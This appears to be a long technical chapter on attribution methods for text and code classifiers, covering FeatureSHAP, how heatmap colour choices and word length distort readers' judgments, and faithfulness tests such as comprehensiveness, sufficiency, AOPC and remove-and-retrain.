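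Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP on code generation and code summarization, not classification. Applying it to a classifier should be simpler, since the class probability can replace the similarity measure. But FeatureSHAP's scores lie between 0 and 1, so in their present form they could not show that a statement counts against a class, as `int` did for the SQL detector.

In the main experiment, the researchers inserted an irrelevant feature into each input, such as a sentence about zebras in a request for a sorting function. They kept only the cases in which the model's output stayed exactly the same, and measured the inserted feature's share of the total score. Across four models and both tasks, this share averaged 1 to 5 percent for FeatureSHAP and 16 to 19 percent for random scores. TokenSHAP, which scores single tokens, gave the feature's tokens 4 to 10 percent in total. The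 comparison with TokenSHAP and the cost figures first appeared in the 2026 journal version. The December 2025 version compared FeatureSHAP only with random scores and a language model's own ratings.

A reader who knows nothing about the model can pass this test by noticing what is out of place. GPT-5-mini rated the importance of each feature from the text alone, without running the model. When the intruder came from another input in the same collection, GPT-5-mini gave it 1 to 3 percent, about the same as FeatureSHAP's 1 to 4 percent. Passing the test therefore shows that a method ignores obvious distractions, but not that it ranks the real features correctly. The filter also left only 54 of the benchmark's 1,140 prompts for one model.

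To explain one piece of generated code, FeatureSHAP ran the model about 7 times and TokenSHAP about 142 times. With GPT-4.1-nano, FeatureSHAP took about 15 seconds and cost 0.2 cents, while TokenSHAP took 51 seconds and cost 1.5 cents. FeatureSHAP needed fewer runs partly because of a setting that tests only the essential combinations of features. The inputs had about six features on average, judging by the share that random scores gave the intruder, so seven runs is roughly one per feature. With this setting, FeatureSHAP is probably closer to leave-one-out than to a full Shapley calculation.

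Thirty-seven people, mostly doctoral and master's students from the researchers' own network, rated six of the explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both usefulness and what the survey called faithfulness. The second rating measured plausibility, because participants could judge only whether the highlighted parts looked important to them. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but neglected the others.

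Grouping makes a map easier to read and faster to calculate, but it assumes that the features the model relies on match the groups. Vitale and colleagues concede that a model may instead rely on statistical cues, fragments of words or positions in the text, and that splitting the input differently can change the scores. For code, the parser at least splits the same function the same way every time. The language model that splits prompts produced its most common split in 86 percent of runs on average, but in only 20 percent for the least stable prompt.

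The results on wheat suggest that the assumption often fails for the smaller models of code, because much of their wheat was only names, and the same name can occur in several statements. In `withdraw`, the name `balance` occurs in all four features. If a classifier recognises banking code by that name alone, deleting any one feature leaves the name in the other three, so leave-one-out gives every feature a score of zero. A full Shapley calculation gives each feature a quarter of the total, which makes it look as if the classifier had used the whole function. Token-level leave-one-out also fails, since it removes only one of the six occurrences at a time. Renaming `balance` everywhere and running the classifier again would reveal the dependence, and the renamed function would still be valid Python.

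## Showing scores as colours, and what readers see

Turning scores into a heatmap involves choosing which pieces of words to join, how strongly to colour the highest score, whether to distinguish positive from negative scores, and which words to leave blank. These choices can make the same scores look quite different. Readers can misjudge even a carefully drawn heatmap, because how important a word seems also depends on its length and the colours of the words beside it.

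### Joining pieces into words

Suppose a classifier splits "lackadaisical" into three pieces with scores of −0.20, +0.05 and +0.12. Colouring each piece separately would show the first part of the word as evidence against the class and the rest as evidence for it. Software often joins the pieces instead, and the word's colour then depends on the rule used to combine their scores.

| Rule | Score for the word | What the reader sees |
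|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | −0.03 | Almost no colour |
| Average them | −0.01 | Even less colour |
| Keep the score furthest from zero | −0.20 | Clear evidence against the class |
| Add the sizes and ignore the signs | 0.37 | A strong colour with no direction |

Adding the scores of a word's pieces works well for Shapley values because it preserves the total for the whole text. Averaging makes a rare word look weaker if several of its pieces have little effect. As with lines of code, none of these rules reliably turns leave-one-out scores into the effect of removing the whole word.

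*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (2024) describes a display that can combine token scores into words, sentences or paragraphs, so that a developer can see how much a whole worked example in a long prompt mattered. The display extends PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool* (LIT, formerly the Language Interpretability Tool), a program for inspecting models.

The SHAP library automatically joins tokens that matter mainly in combination. According to its documentation, it shows a group as one block by default if the separate effects of the group's parts are less than 1 percent of their interaction. This rule would not join "not bad", because each word's effect on an empty text is far more than 1 percent of the interaction between the two.

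A block can also be large because the calculation stopped before splitting it. One of the film reviews in SHAP's *text plot*, a demonstration from the library's documentation, contains a block of 82 tokens with a total score of +1.306, or about 0.016 per token. The single word "ran" scores −0.396. In a copy of the plotting code on Hugging Face, the colour depends on the block's total, so all 82 tokens get a stronger colour than "ran". A reader could easily mistake the block for several lines of strong evidence, but the method shows only that the passage matters as a whole.

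Two maps of the same text are hard to compare if they score different units. In the Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT), LIME scores words split at spaces and punctuation, while the gradient methods score the model's own tokens, so the results are often not comparable, according to the tool's documentation, *Salience Maps for Text*.

### How strong a colour each score gets

Many displays give full colour to the strongest score in the text and scale the rest accordingly:

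$$\text{intensity}_i = \frac{|s_i|}{\max_j |s_j|}$$

The table gives the colour intensity, in percent, for two invented reviews under three ways of scaling. In the first review, the highest leave-one-out score is 0.40, for "superb". In the second, a dry summary, the highest is 0.04, for "lasts".

| Review | Word | Score | Each review scaled by its own top score | Both scaled by the higher top score | Full colour at a score of 1 |
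|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | superb | +0.40 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| First | cast | +0.10 | 25 | 25 | 10 |
| Second | lasts | +0.04 | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| Second | hours | +0.01 | 25 | 2.5 | 1 |

If red stands for positive scores and each review is scaled separately, "superb" in the first review and "lasts" in the second get the same full red, even though deleting "superb" lowers the probability by 40 percentage points and deleting "lasts" lowers it by only 4. If the classifier rated the second review positive with a probability of 0.90, no single word would explain much of that, but the map would make "lasts" look as if it did.

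Scaling each text separately is reasonable for finding its strongest words. Comparing texts requires a shared scale, but then one extreme score can make all the other words pale. Li and colleagues reported a score of 104 for "masterpiece". If the scale ended there, "best" at its average score would get less than 5 percent of the full colour.

Captum, an attribution library from Meta, limits the effect of extreme values in its image heatmaps. It finds the highest scores that together make up 2 percent of the total, gives them all full colour and scales the rest by the smallest of them. If that value is almost zero, the software warns that the picture may be misleading. Its text display has no such step because it never rescales the scores. For either kind of display, a legend showing which score gets full colour would let readers notice when the strongest word scores only 0.04.

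### One colour or two, and which words stay blank

Some gradient methods measure only the size of a token's influence, so one colour that fades to white is enough to show their scores. Scores with signs need two colours, to separate positive from negative. For example, "thin" scored −0.05 in "The plot is thin but the acting is superb". If software uses one colour and ignores the signs, "thin" looks like weak evidence for a positive rating. If it drops the negative scores, "thin" looks irrelevant.

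A two-colour scale also needs its neutral colour at zero. *Visualizing Results*, a documentation page for Zennit, another attribution library, describes a signed scale that runs from blue through white to red, with white exactly in the middle. If software stretches such a scale from the lowest score to the highest, white may not fall at zero. The scores in the example sentence ran from −0.05 to +0.53, so white would fall at +0.24. "But", which scored +0.08, would then appear in blue, as if it were evidence against the rating it supported.

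Leaving small scores uncoloured makes a map easier to scan and can hide the random noise in scores near zero. But readers then can't tell whether a blank word scored zero, scored below the cut-off, or was never perturbed by the method. A cut-off based on the differences between repeated runs would be easier to justify than a fixed number such as 0.05, which suits some texts but leaves others blank, as it would the second review.

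### What common tools do by default

The colours have no standard meaning. Red marks evidence for a class in SHAP but evidence against it in Captum and LIT. The table also includes DIANNA, another explanation library with a text display.

| Display | Positive scores | Negative scores | What gets full colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Red | Blue | The largest score, positive or negative, in the text or set of texts |
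| Captum | Green | Red | Scores of 1 or more, or −1 or less |
| Learning Interpretability Tool, signed methods | Green | Red or pink | Scores at the ends of a range from −1 to 1 |
| Learning Interpretability Tool, unsigned methods | Purple | None | Scores of 1 |
| DIANNA | Red | Blue | Scores of 1 or −1 |

SHAP uses one colour range for all the texts that a developer plots together, so a text's colours can change when it is plotted alone. In the documentation's set of three film reviews, the score furthest from zero is −2.169 for "Stinks", which is part of a film's title. The block of 82 tokens with +1.306 therefore gets about 60 percent of the full colour. SHAP hides the numbers until the reader clicks on a word, but it draws a bar above the text that shows how the scores add up to the model's output. According to the documentation, this bar gives much more quantitative information than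 the colours.

Captum sets the lightness of a word's background from its score. White has a lightness of 100 percent, and the strongest green has 50. A score of +0.40 gives 80 percent, and +0.04 gives 98 percent, which is hard to see. Because of rounding, positive scores below 0.02 stay completely white. Negative scores get slightly paler colours, with −0.40 giving 84 percent and no colour appearing until −0.025.

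Captum's fixed scale makes texts comparable only when most scores lie between −1 and 1. SHAP's demonstration explains logits, and in one review "But" scores 2.49 and "still," scores 1.319. Captum would show both in the same full green because both exceed 1. A developer can divide the scores by some number first, but must then choose whether to scale each text separately or all of them together.

In the programming language R, LIME colours words in steps. According to its source code, *plot text*, the shade changes with every 20 percent of the weight a word holds, and positive and negative weights have separate shades. Steps are easier to tell apart than a continuous fade, but they can make nearly equal scores look different. Two words with 39 and 41 percent get different shades, while two with 21 and 39 percent get the same one. Because the shades depend on shares, multiplying every score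 in a text by ten would leave the colours unchanged, as it would in SHAP.

### Colour blindness and coloured code

Red and green are a poor pair for a heatmap because readers with the common forms of colour blindness may see how strong a score is but not its sign. They then can't tell whether a word counted for or against the prediction. Blue and red, which SHAP and DIANNA use, are usually easier to tell apart.

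Google's cloud service lets developers choose between a pink-green colour scale and viridis, which runs from yellow through green to blue. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* describes viridis as easier to see for people with colour blindness. In viridis, positive scores are yellow and negative ones are blue, which leaves green for scores near zero. Unimportant words would then be green, so readers could no longer find the important ones by looking for colour. Printing a plus or minus sign beside the strongest words would help every reader, whatever the colours.

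Most editors already show keywords, strings and comments in source code in different colours, and a heatmap adds a second set with an unrelated meaning. A green string on a green background may be unreadable. Captum avoids this by printing every word in black, but that would remove the syntax colours programmers use to navigate a function. Captum's colour scale also fades to white, so on a dark screen the words with no influence would be the brightest.

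The confusion can be worse in code review, where tools commonly show added lines in green and deleted lines in red. If the same colours were used for token scores from a classifier that predicts whether a change will slow the software down, a programmer could mistake evidence against the prediction for a deleted line. Bars in the margin would avoid this, but they show one score per line rather than one per token.

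### How readers judge coloured words

Schuff and colleagues tested whether people read these colours as intended. In their main study, 50 crowd workers each saw 150 short sentences from English reviews, with every word shaded somewhere between white and red. The researchers told the workers that a model was judging the sentiment, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how important they thought one randomly chosen word in each sentence had been to the model. This produced 7,500 ratings.

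The shades were assigned at random, not by a model, so "terrible" was as likely to be pale as "the". This let the researchers separate the effect of the colour from that of the word. A medium red has no correct rating, whether 4 or 5, so the researchers could not mark ratings right or wrong. They instead fitted a statistical model that predicts the ratings from colour, word length and other factors, while allowing for people who generally give high or low ratings. If length still affects the rating of equally coloured words, something other than the score is influencing the reader.

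They repeated the study in German with 25 participants and 3,750 ratings, this time describing the model as a fact checker. A third study again used English reviews, with real scores from Integrated Gradients. Its 60 participants gave 9,000 ratings, split equally between ordinary heatmaps and two alternative displays. The table lists which factors had a statistically significant effect with ordinary heatmaps.

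| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order in which sentences appeared | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
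| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Position in the sentence | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No |
| Grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

Colour had by far the largest effect on ratings in the main study, so participants were paying attention to the map. Word length is the distortion with the strongest evidence. In English, ratings rose with length up to about eight characters and then fell, while in German they levelled off at around 15 characters. Schuff and colleagues suspect the rise comes from the larger coloured area behind a longer word. The "No" entries for the third study are weak evidence that a factor has no effect, because only 3,000 of that study's ratings came from ordinary heatmaps.

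Participants in the main study gave increasingly high ratings through to the end of the 150 sentences, while in the German study ratings stopped rising about halfway. The researchers think that people gave lower ratings at first to leave room for stronger colours. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, perhaps because a longer sentence shows more shades, which makes readers more reluctant to give any one of them the maximum rating.

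Readers also judged each word's shade relative to the words around it. One participant counted four levels of red in a sentence and gave the third-darkest word a 3. A shared colour scale may therefore help less than it should. In the second review, where all the words are pale, a reader could still pick out "lasts" as important because it is the darkest. Other participants treated very light shades as no colour, and one inferred that the model had probably not noticed a pale word.

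Participants rated strongly positive or negative words as more important than neutral words of the same colour, which suggests that they mixed their own opinions into the ratings. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they could not see why it would matter. Participants may have misread the colours, or they may have read them correctly but not believed them, since the question asked what they thought had been important to the model. Either way, a reader who discounts implausible words would miss shortcuts such as "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

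### Bars and corrected colours

The third study also tested two displays designed to reduce these distortions. One left the text uncoloured and showed each score as a bar in a separate area. All bars had the same width, so long words got no extra colour, and the top and bottom of the area marked 1 and 0. With this display, the effect of word length almost disappeared. Participants gave lower ratings overall than with the heatmap, but their ratings otherwise varied with the scores in much the same way.

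The other display kept the heatmap and changed its shades. The statistical model from the first study predicted which words readers would overrate or underrate, and an algorithm lightened the overrated words and darkened the underrated ones in small steps. For "Great people!", the adjustment removed 94.9 percent of the predicted bias. That percentage was calculated with the same model used to make the adjustment, so it does not measure what readers saw.

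When people rated the corrected heatmaps, presentation order no longer affected their ratings. Word length still distorted the ratings about as much as before, though the effect had a different shape. The correction also raised ratings overall, particularly for words with weak colours.

Neither display removed most of the other distortions. Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed reference points to stop people from judging words relative to the rest of the sentence, but people still did. Bars seem the safer choice because equal scores still look equal, whereas corrected colours can give two words with the same score different shades, which will mislead anyone comparing scores. To correct colours for presentation order, the software must also track how many maps the reader has already seen.

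### The influence of neighbouring words

A reader is likely to treat "New York" as a unit even if the scores of its two words are far apart. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, tested whether the colour of one word changes the perceived importance of the next. They asked 100 crowd workers the same question about words in 150 Wikipedia sentences and described the model as one that distinguishes facts from non-facts. Of the workers, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP values from a real model. They divided all SHAP values by 0.405, the largest in their data, so that the sentences shared one colour scale.

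They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase, such as "ice hockey" or "New Zealand", if the words formed a small grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often. In "headquartered in New York since", "York" has a word from the same phrase on its left and an unrelated word on its right.

With random scores, a strongly coloured left neighbour from the same phrase made a word of medium colour seem more important. An unrelated neighbour on either side made the word seem less important by comparison. A right neighbour from the same phrase had no significant effect.

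With SHAP values, only right neighbours from the same phrase had a significant effect. They made pale words seem more important if the neighbour was darker, and words of medium colour less important. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP values of adjacent words are related, whereas random scores are independent. The second group was also only about half the size of the first. Two of the three significant effects with random scores were only just significant (p = 0.038 and 0.049), although similar patterns appeared when the researchers changed their definition of a phrase. The evidence that neighbours affect how important a word seems is therefore stronger than the evidence for any rule about left and right, and it would be premature to base a colour correction on these results.

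Word length and presentation order affected the ratings in both experiments, but sentence length affected them in neither. In five experiments, including these two, words of the same colour seemed unequally important when their lengths differed. Jacovi and colleagues question whether readers should be shown scores for single words. Showing "New York" as one block would prevent its two words from distorting each other's perceived importance, but neighbouring words could still affect the block, which would also cover a larger area than either word.

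### From short sentences to source code

The participants in all of these experiments were laypeople who rated importance but did not have to use the maps for anything. Distorted ratings do not establish that people would make worse decisions with the maps, which would have to be tested in different experiments. The English review sentences had at most about 11 words and punctuation marks. They were also highlighted in shades of a single colour, so the results provide little evidence of how people weigh red words against blue ones.

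Applying these results to programmers reading code is an inference. If a larger coloured area makes a word seem more important, short operators will seem less important than their scores indicate. In the SQL injection example, `+`, which joins the strings, scored +0.31 and `execute` scored +0.22, but in a fixed-width font `execute` has seven times as much coloured background. A programmer might therefore look first at the function call.

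Readers' responses to long identifiers are harder to predict, because English ratings fell again above eight characters and the main study's analysis excluded words of 20 characters or more, a length that names in code often reach. Programmers may also have learned to notice a single misplaced operator, which could offset its smaller coloured area. Their expectations could matter more than either effect. Someone who already suspects `execute` may take a pale colour on it as confirmation and dismiss a strong colour on a bracket, even if the detector relied on the bracket.

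## Testing an explanation by deleting what it highlights

Even a well-drawn heatmap misleads if the scores behind it are wrong. The usual way to check the scores is to remove the highest-scoring tokens, run the classifier again and measure how far its confidence falls. A large drop supports the explanation, but the size of the drop also depends on the model, the class and what replaces the missing tokens.

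### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two usual measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets. Both use the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the full input. Comprehensiveness is how much that probability falls when the highlighted tokens are removed, and sufficiency is how much it falls when only those tokens are kept.

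$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

Suppose a spam filter gives the message "Claim your free prize before midnight" a 0.90 probability of being spam, and a heatmap highlights "free" and "prize". Without these words, the probability falls to 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.55. With only these words, the probability is 0.80, so sufficiency is 0.10. Both scores are good. Despite its name, sufficiency should be low, because it measures how far the probability falls when the rest of the message is deleted.

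An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In the earlier example, where "superb" or "wonderful" alone gave a probability of 0.9, highlighting only "superb" gives a perfect sufficiency of 0 because that word is enough for the prediction. The comprehensiveness is also 0, as bad as for an irrelevant word, because "wonderful" keeps the probability at 0.9 when "superb" is deleted. In "not bad", highlighting only "not" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency of 0.3 because the prediction depends on both words.

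Highlighting the whole text would give a perfect sufficiency score, so a fair comparison has to fix the number of highlighted tokens. DeYoung and colleagues set this number to the average length of the passages that human annotators marked in each dataset.

### The area over the perturbation curve

A single cut-off tests only part of a ranking. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens and average the results. If $r_k$ contains the tokens removed at level $k$ and there are $|B|$ levels, the average is

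$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|B|}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\bigr]$$

AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve, which plots the remaining confidence against the number of removed tokens. The area above the curve is large when confidence falls fast. The sufficiency version keeps the top tokens at each level instead of removing them.

If the falls at the five levels are 0.05, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.60, they add up to 1.70. The formula divides by six because it also counts the starting point, where nothing has been deleted, so the AOPC is 0.28. Hase and colleagues leave out the starting point and the 1 percent level and divide by four, which gives 0.41 for the same explanation. Short texts add a rounding problem. The average input in one ERASER dataset has 16 tokens, so 1 percent and 5 percent of it are both less than one token.

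DeYoung and colleagues reported these averages for several methods, with random scores for comparison. The table shows their results for a BERT-based classifier on film reviews and entailment.

| Source of the scores | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Entailment: comprehensiveness | Entailment: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
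| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The other rows can only be interpreted by comparison with the random row. On entailment, attention's sufficiency of 0.583 is worse than the random score, which means that the tokens with the highest attention weights preserved less confidence than randomly chosen ones. LIME did best on both measures on six of the seven datasets. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the passages people had marked (0.417, against 0.280 for LIME and 0.259 for random scores), so ranking the methods by plausibility would have given a different order.

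### Judging deletion by deletion

LIME's lead has an obvious possible cause, since it derives its scores from deletions and the test then deletes words.

If the test removes a single token $i$ and uses the same replacement function as leave-one-out, comprehensiveness is $f(x) - f(x \setminus \{i\})$, which is exactly that token's leave-one-out score. No other method can therefore beat leave-one-out on this test, however accurately that method describes the model. This is not guaranteed when the test removes two or more tokens, because leave-one-out can miss redundant words such as "superb" and "wonderful".

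Despite this circularity, the test is still useful. Someone who wants to know which words to delete from a message so that it passes the filter should prefer the method that does best on the test. But its result isn't independent evidence that the method describes how the classifier works in general.

Liu and colleagues point out that comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on the ranking of tokens, so they don't check whether a score has the right sign. Their violation test replaces the token with the largest absolute score and records a violation if the confidence moves opposite to the direction the sign indicates. They applied it to nine methods on nine datasets, including questions about pictures, and most of the methods had a problem with violations. Raw attention did worst, as expected, since its weights are never negative. Leave-one-out would again pass automatically if the test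 replaced tokens in the same way as leave-one-out does, because its score is the change in confidence that the test measures.

### Confidence that comes back

The unfamiliar inputs that distort scores can distort these tests too. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, give an example from a film review, "The beautiful images and solemn words", which a classifier rated positive with 99.1 percent confidence. Integrated Gradients ranked "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" highest. Replacing them one by one with the unknown-word symbol lowered the confidence to 97.6, 96.4 and finally 71.7 percent. As more words were replaced, the confidence rose again, reaching 94.8 percent when only "words" was left.

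Comprehensiveness is 0.27 after three deletions and 0.04 after five. The extra deletions lower the average, but they aren't evidence that the first three words were badly chosen. Deleting the words outright didn't change the rating either, and the classifier still rated the single word "words" positive with 94.6 percent confidence. A test that continues until the label changes would give this explanation the worst possible score.

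### Scores that depend on the model

Researchers have also used AOPC to claim that one model is easier to explain faithfully than another. In *Normalized AOPC* (2024), Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compare AOPC scores across models, including the one by Hase and colleagues. Edin and colleagues argue that such comparisons are invalid because the best and worst possible scores differ between models.

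The simplest demonstration uses two linear models, each with four inputs equal to 1. In the first model, the inputs contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the output. Removing them one at a time, largest contribution first, gives cumulative falls in the output of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, which average 0.75. In the second model, the inputs contribute 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the cumulative falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are exactly right, and the second scores higher only because its model relies mostly on one input.

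Interactions between inputs have a similar effect. The table adds two models that treat the inputs as two pairs, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It also lists the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal can reach.

| How the model uses its four inputs | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up, spread over all four | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Contributions add up, mostly from one | 0.35 | 0.90 |
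| Either input of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both inputs of a pair are necessary | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible explanation of the last model gets a higher comprehensiveness score than the best possible explanation of the model above it. Trained language models also differ in the highest score an explanation can get. On the same dataset, this limit averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the first and poor for the second.

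Edin and colleagues correct for this by placing each score between its own limits, $L$ and $U$:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - L}{U - L}$$

(The printed formula has the upper limit in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the lower limit.) With the correction, both correct explanations of the linear models have a comprehensiveness of 1. In experiments with twelve models, eight attribution methods and five datasets, the correction could substantially change which models ranked as most faithful.

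For a single input and model, the correction only shifts and stretches the scale, so it cannot change which of two explanations scores higher. But it can change an average over many inputs, because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. An exact search tries every order in which the words can be removed, and a text of 12 words has 479 million such orders. Beam search is faster because it builds the orders step by step and keeps only the best few at each step. When it keeps five, it needs up to about 87,000 runs of the classifier for a review of 132 words, the median length in the researchers' sample of long film reviews. One of the five datasets required keeping 1,000 orders instead of five. The correction also leaves the masked texts as unnatural as before, and the limits themselves are calculated from the model's outputs on such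 texts.

### Scores that depend on the class

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives a text containing only mask symbols a 0.85 probability of being positive. A positive review that starts at 0.95 loses only 0.10 once every token is masked, whatever order the test masks them in. A negative review that starts at 0.95 for "negative" ends at 0.15, a loss of 0.80. The test could then rate the explanations of negative reviews much higher, even if both sets are equally accurate.

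Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, studied this effect on sequences of measurements rather than text. They tested five attribution methods on four datasets and two neural networks, replacing the removed points with values such as zeros, random noise or local averages. Their degradation score is the average gap between two confidence curves, one from removing the most important points first and the other from removing the least important first. It ranges from −1 to 1.

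The test worked well for some classes and hardly at all for others, and the replacement rules with the best overall results often had the largest differences between classes. Baer and colleagues think the classifiers had learned to associate certain replacement values, such as zero, with certain classes. This might also explain an earlier benchmark of 16 replacement rules, in which, on most datasets, at most 60 percent of the samples changed their label.

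They propose subtracting a penalty from the average score $\overline{\text{DS}}$:

$$\text{DS}_c = \overline{\text{DS}} - \alpha\Delta$$

With two classes, $\Delta$ is half the difference between their average scores, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If explanations score 1 for one class and 0 for the other, the plain average is 0.5, which seems acceptable, but the adjusted score with $\alpha = 1$ is 0. The penalty reveals the imbalance but not its cause, which could be the replacement value or explanations that really are worse for one class. Reporting each class separately would preserve more information.

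Crothers and colleagues found a related problem in text, where a class can be hard to reach by deleting words because of what the class means. They masked the highest-scoring words in online comments until a classifier changed its decision about whether the comment was toxic. BERT and RoBERTa performed almost equally well, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy for unequal classes) of 90.3 and 90.7. But RoBERTa's decision never changed for 86 percent of the comments, compared with 9 percent for BERT. On their faithfulness measure, which is higher when masking fewer words is enough to change the decision, BERT scored 30.4 and RoBERTa 11.8.

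About 91 percent of the comments in the dataset were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. If the tested sample had a similar mix, BERT must have classified most of the harmless comments as toxic at some point during the masking. RoBERTa's low score therefore seems to come from a strength of the classifier, not a fault in its explanations.

### Searching for the best score

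If a good explanation is one whose removal lowers confidence the most, a computer can search for it directly. Hase and colleagues compared several search methods with LIME, Integrated Gradients and other attribution methods. They trained BERT classifiers on six datasets, ten times each with different random seeds, and used 500 test inputs per dataset for the comparison. Each method was limited to the same number of model runs per explanation, typically 1,000.

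The simplest search tries random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score. The researchers' own method, Parallel Local Search, starts from ten random sets. It repeatedly tries a similar set in place of each one and switches to it only if the score improves. The table gives comprehensiveness followed by sufficiency, in percentage points, for classifiers with ordinary training on five of the datasets.

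| Dataset | LIME | Random search | Parallel Local Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (entailment) | 82.2 / 20.0 | 87.4 / −1.5 | 88.0 / −1.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 52.0 / 2.2 | 55.8 / −0.6 | 72.8 / −1.2 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 47.6 / −16.1 | 42.8 / −17.1 | 56.3 / −20.8 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 33.9 / −0.2 | 32.5 / −1.5 | 37.7 / −2.0 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 39.8 / −5.2 | 35.3 / −7.4 | 40.0 / −10.2 |

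Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search over all six datasets. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, which covered five of these datasets with both ordinary and specially trained classifiers. LIME did poorly, but the comparison was uneven because the searches used the score they were trying to improve, while LIME fitted a linear formula without it. The searches could also choose a new set of tokens for each level of removal, so the best 5 percent need not be among the best 10 percent, whereas a heatmap has to use one ranking for all levels.

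*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that developers should search for the explanation that scores best on a measure of quality and use what the search finds. Every such measure implies a definition of the best explanation, so it makes little sense to build a method on other principles and hope that it scores well. The paper uses beam search to optimise comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In a series of tests, its explanations did about as well as LIME's or better.

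This is convincing for someone who accepts the measure as a definition, but a very good score can be misleading as evidence of what the classifier relied on. When the question about Astor's money was reduced to "did", the reading model's confidence rose by 0.13. Keeping only that word therefore has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the score for keeping the whole question. A search for low sufficiency would select "did", although the full question contains far more that the model could have used. The negative figures in the table mean that these classifiers were also more confident, on average, about the remaining words than about the full text.

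Some of the high scores came from unfamiliar inputs. When Hase and colleagues repeated random search on BoolQ with classifiers trained on texts with missing tokens, comprehensiveness fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. They believe a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme with inputs it has never learned to handle. The fall doesn't show that the new explanations are worse, because the two sets of classifiers may differ in the range of scores they can reach. Hase and colleagues recommend their search only for classifiers trained this way, where a high score depends less on how the model happens to react to missing tokens.

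In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) go further and treat the explanation that scores best across ten such measures as the correct one, because the true one is unknown. They collect explanations from existing methods, discard those that do poorly on any of the ten measures, and train a network to produce similar ones. On 12 tasks with images, text and tables, the network had the best overall results on the same ten measures. Since those measures also selected its training examples, the result shows that the training worked, but it can't show that the measures identify the tokens a model used.

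DeepFaith's proof that one set of scores can be optimal on all ten measures also assumes that such scores exist, but none exist for "not bad". Removing "not" changes the probability by 0.6, but removing both words changes it by only 0.2. DeepFaith's scores are never negative, so the total for both words cannot be lower than the score for "not" alone, and no choice of scores ranks these two removals correctly.

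A better test of an optimised explanation is one that the search did not optimise for, such as a test with a different replacement function or a planted shortcut. If the chosen tokens still matter in that test, the search has probably found something about the classifier and not only about the test it optimised for.

### Retraining after the removal

Retraining the model is one way to deal with unnatural inputs. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It removes the features ranked most important from all the training and test examples, trains a new model on what is left and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained on inputs with similar gaps, a fall in accuracy indicates that the removed features contained useful information, not merely that the inputs were unfamiliar.

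But ROAR no longer tests the original classifier. If the explanations correctly highlight "superb" and ROAR deletes it, the retrained model can learn to use "wonderful" instead and stay just as accurate, which makes a faithful explanation look wrong. Madsen and others addressed this in a recursive version for text. After each round of retraining, it recalculates the scores with the new model before removing more tokens. The new scores highlight "wonderful", so the next round removes that too. However, the later scores explain retrained models that nobody intends to use.

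Both versions need many training runs. Testing five attribution methods at ten levels of removal takes 50 runs, even without repeats for different random seeds. As Hase and colleagues point out, ROAR can also evaluate explanations only as a large set, so it can't show whether the heatmap for one message is accurate. The gaps might even help the new model if their positions differ between the classes.

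### Rewriting instead of erasing

*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) keeps the original model and replaces the highlighted words with fluent text. A second language model, the editor, is trained to fill gaps so that a text fits a given label. The test masks the top-ranked 10 percent of tokens, and the editor fills the gaps to fit the label the original model ranked second. If the original model's prediction does not change, the test masks another 10 percent, up to 50 percent. A faithful ranking should need fewer masked tokens to change the prediction.

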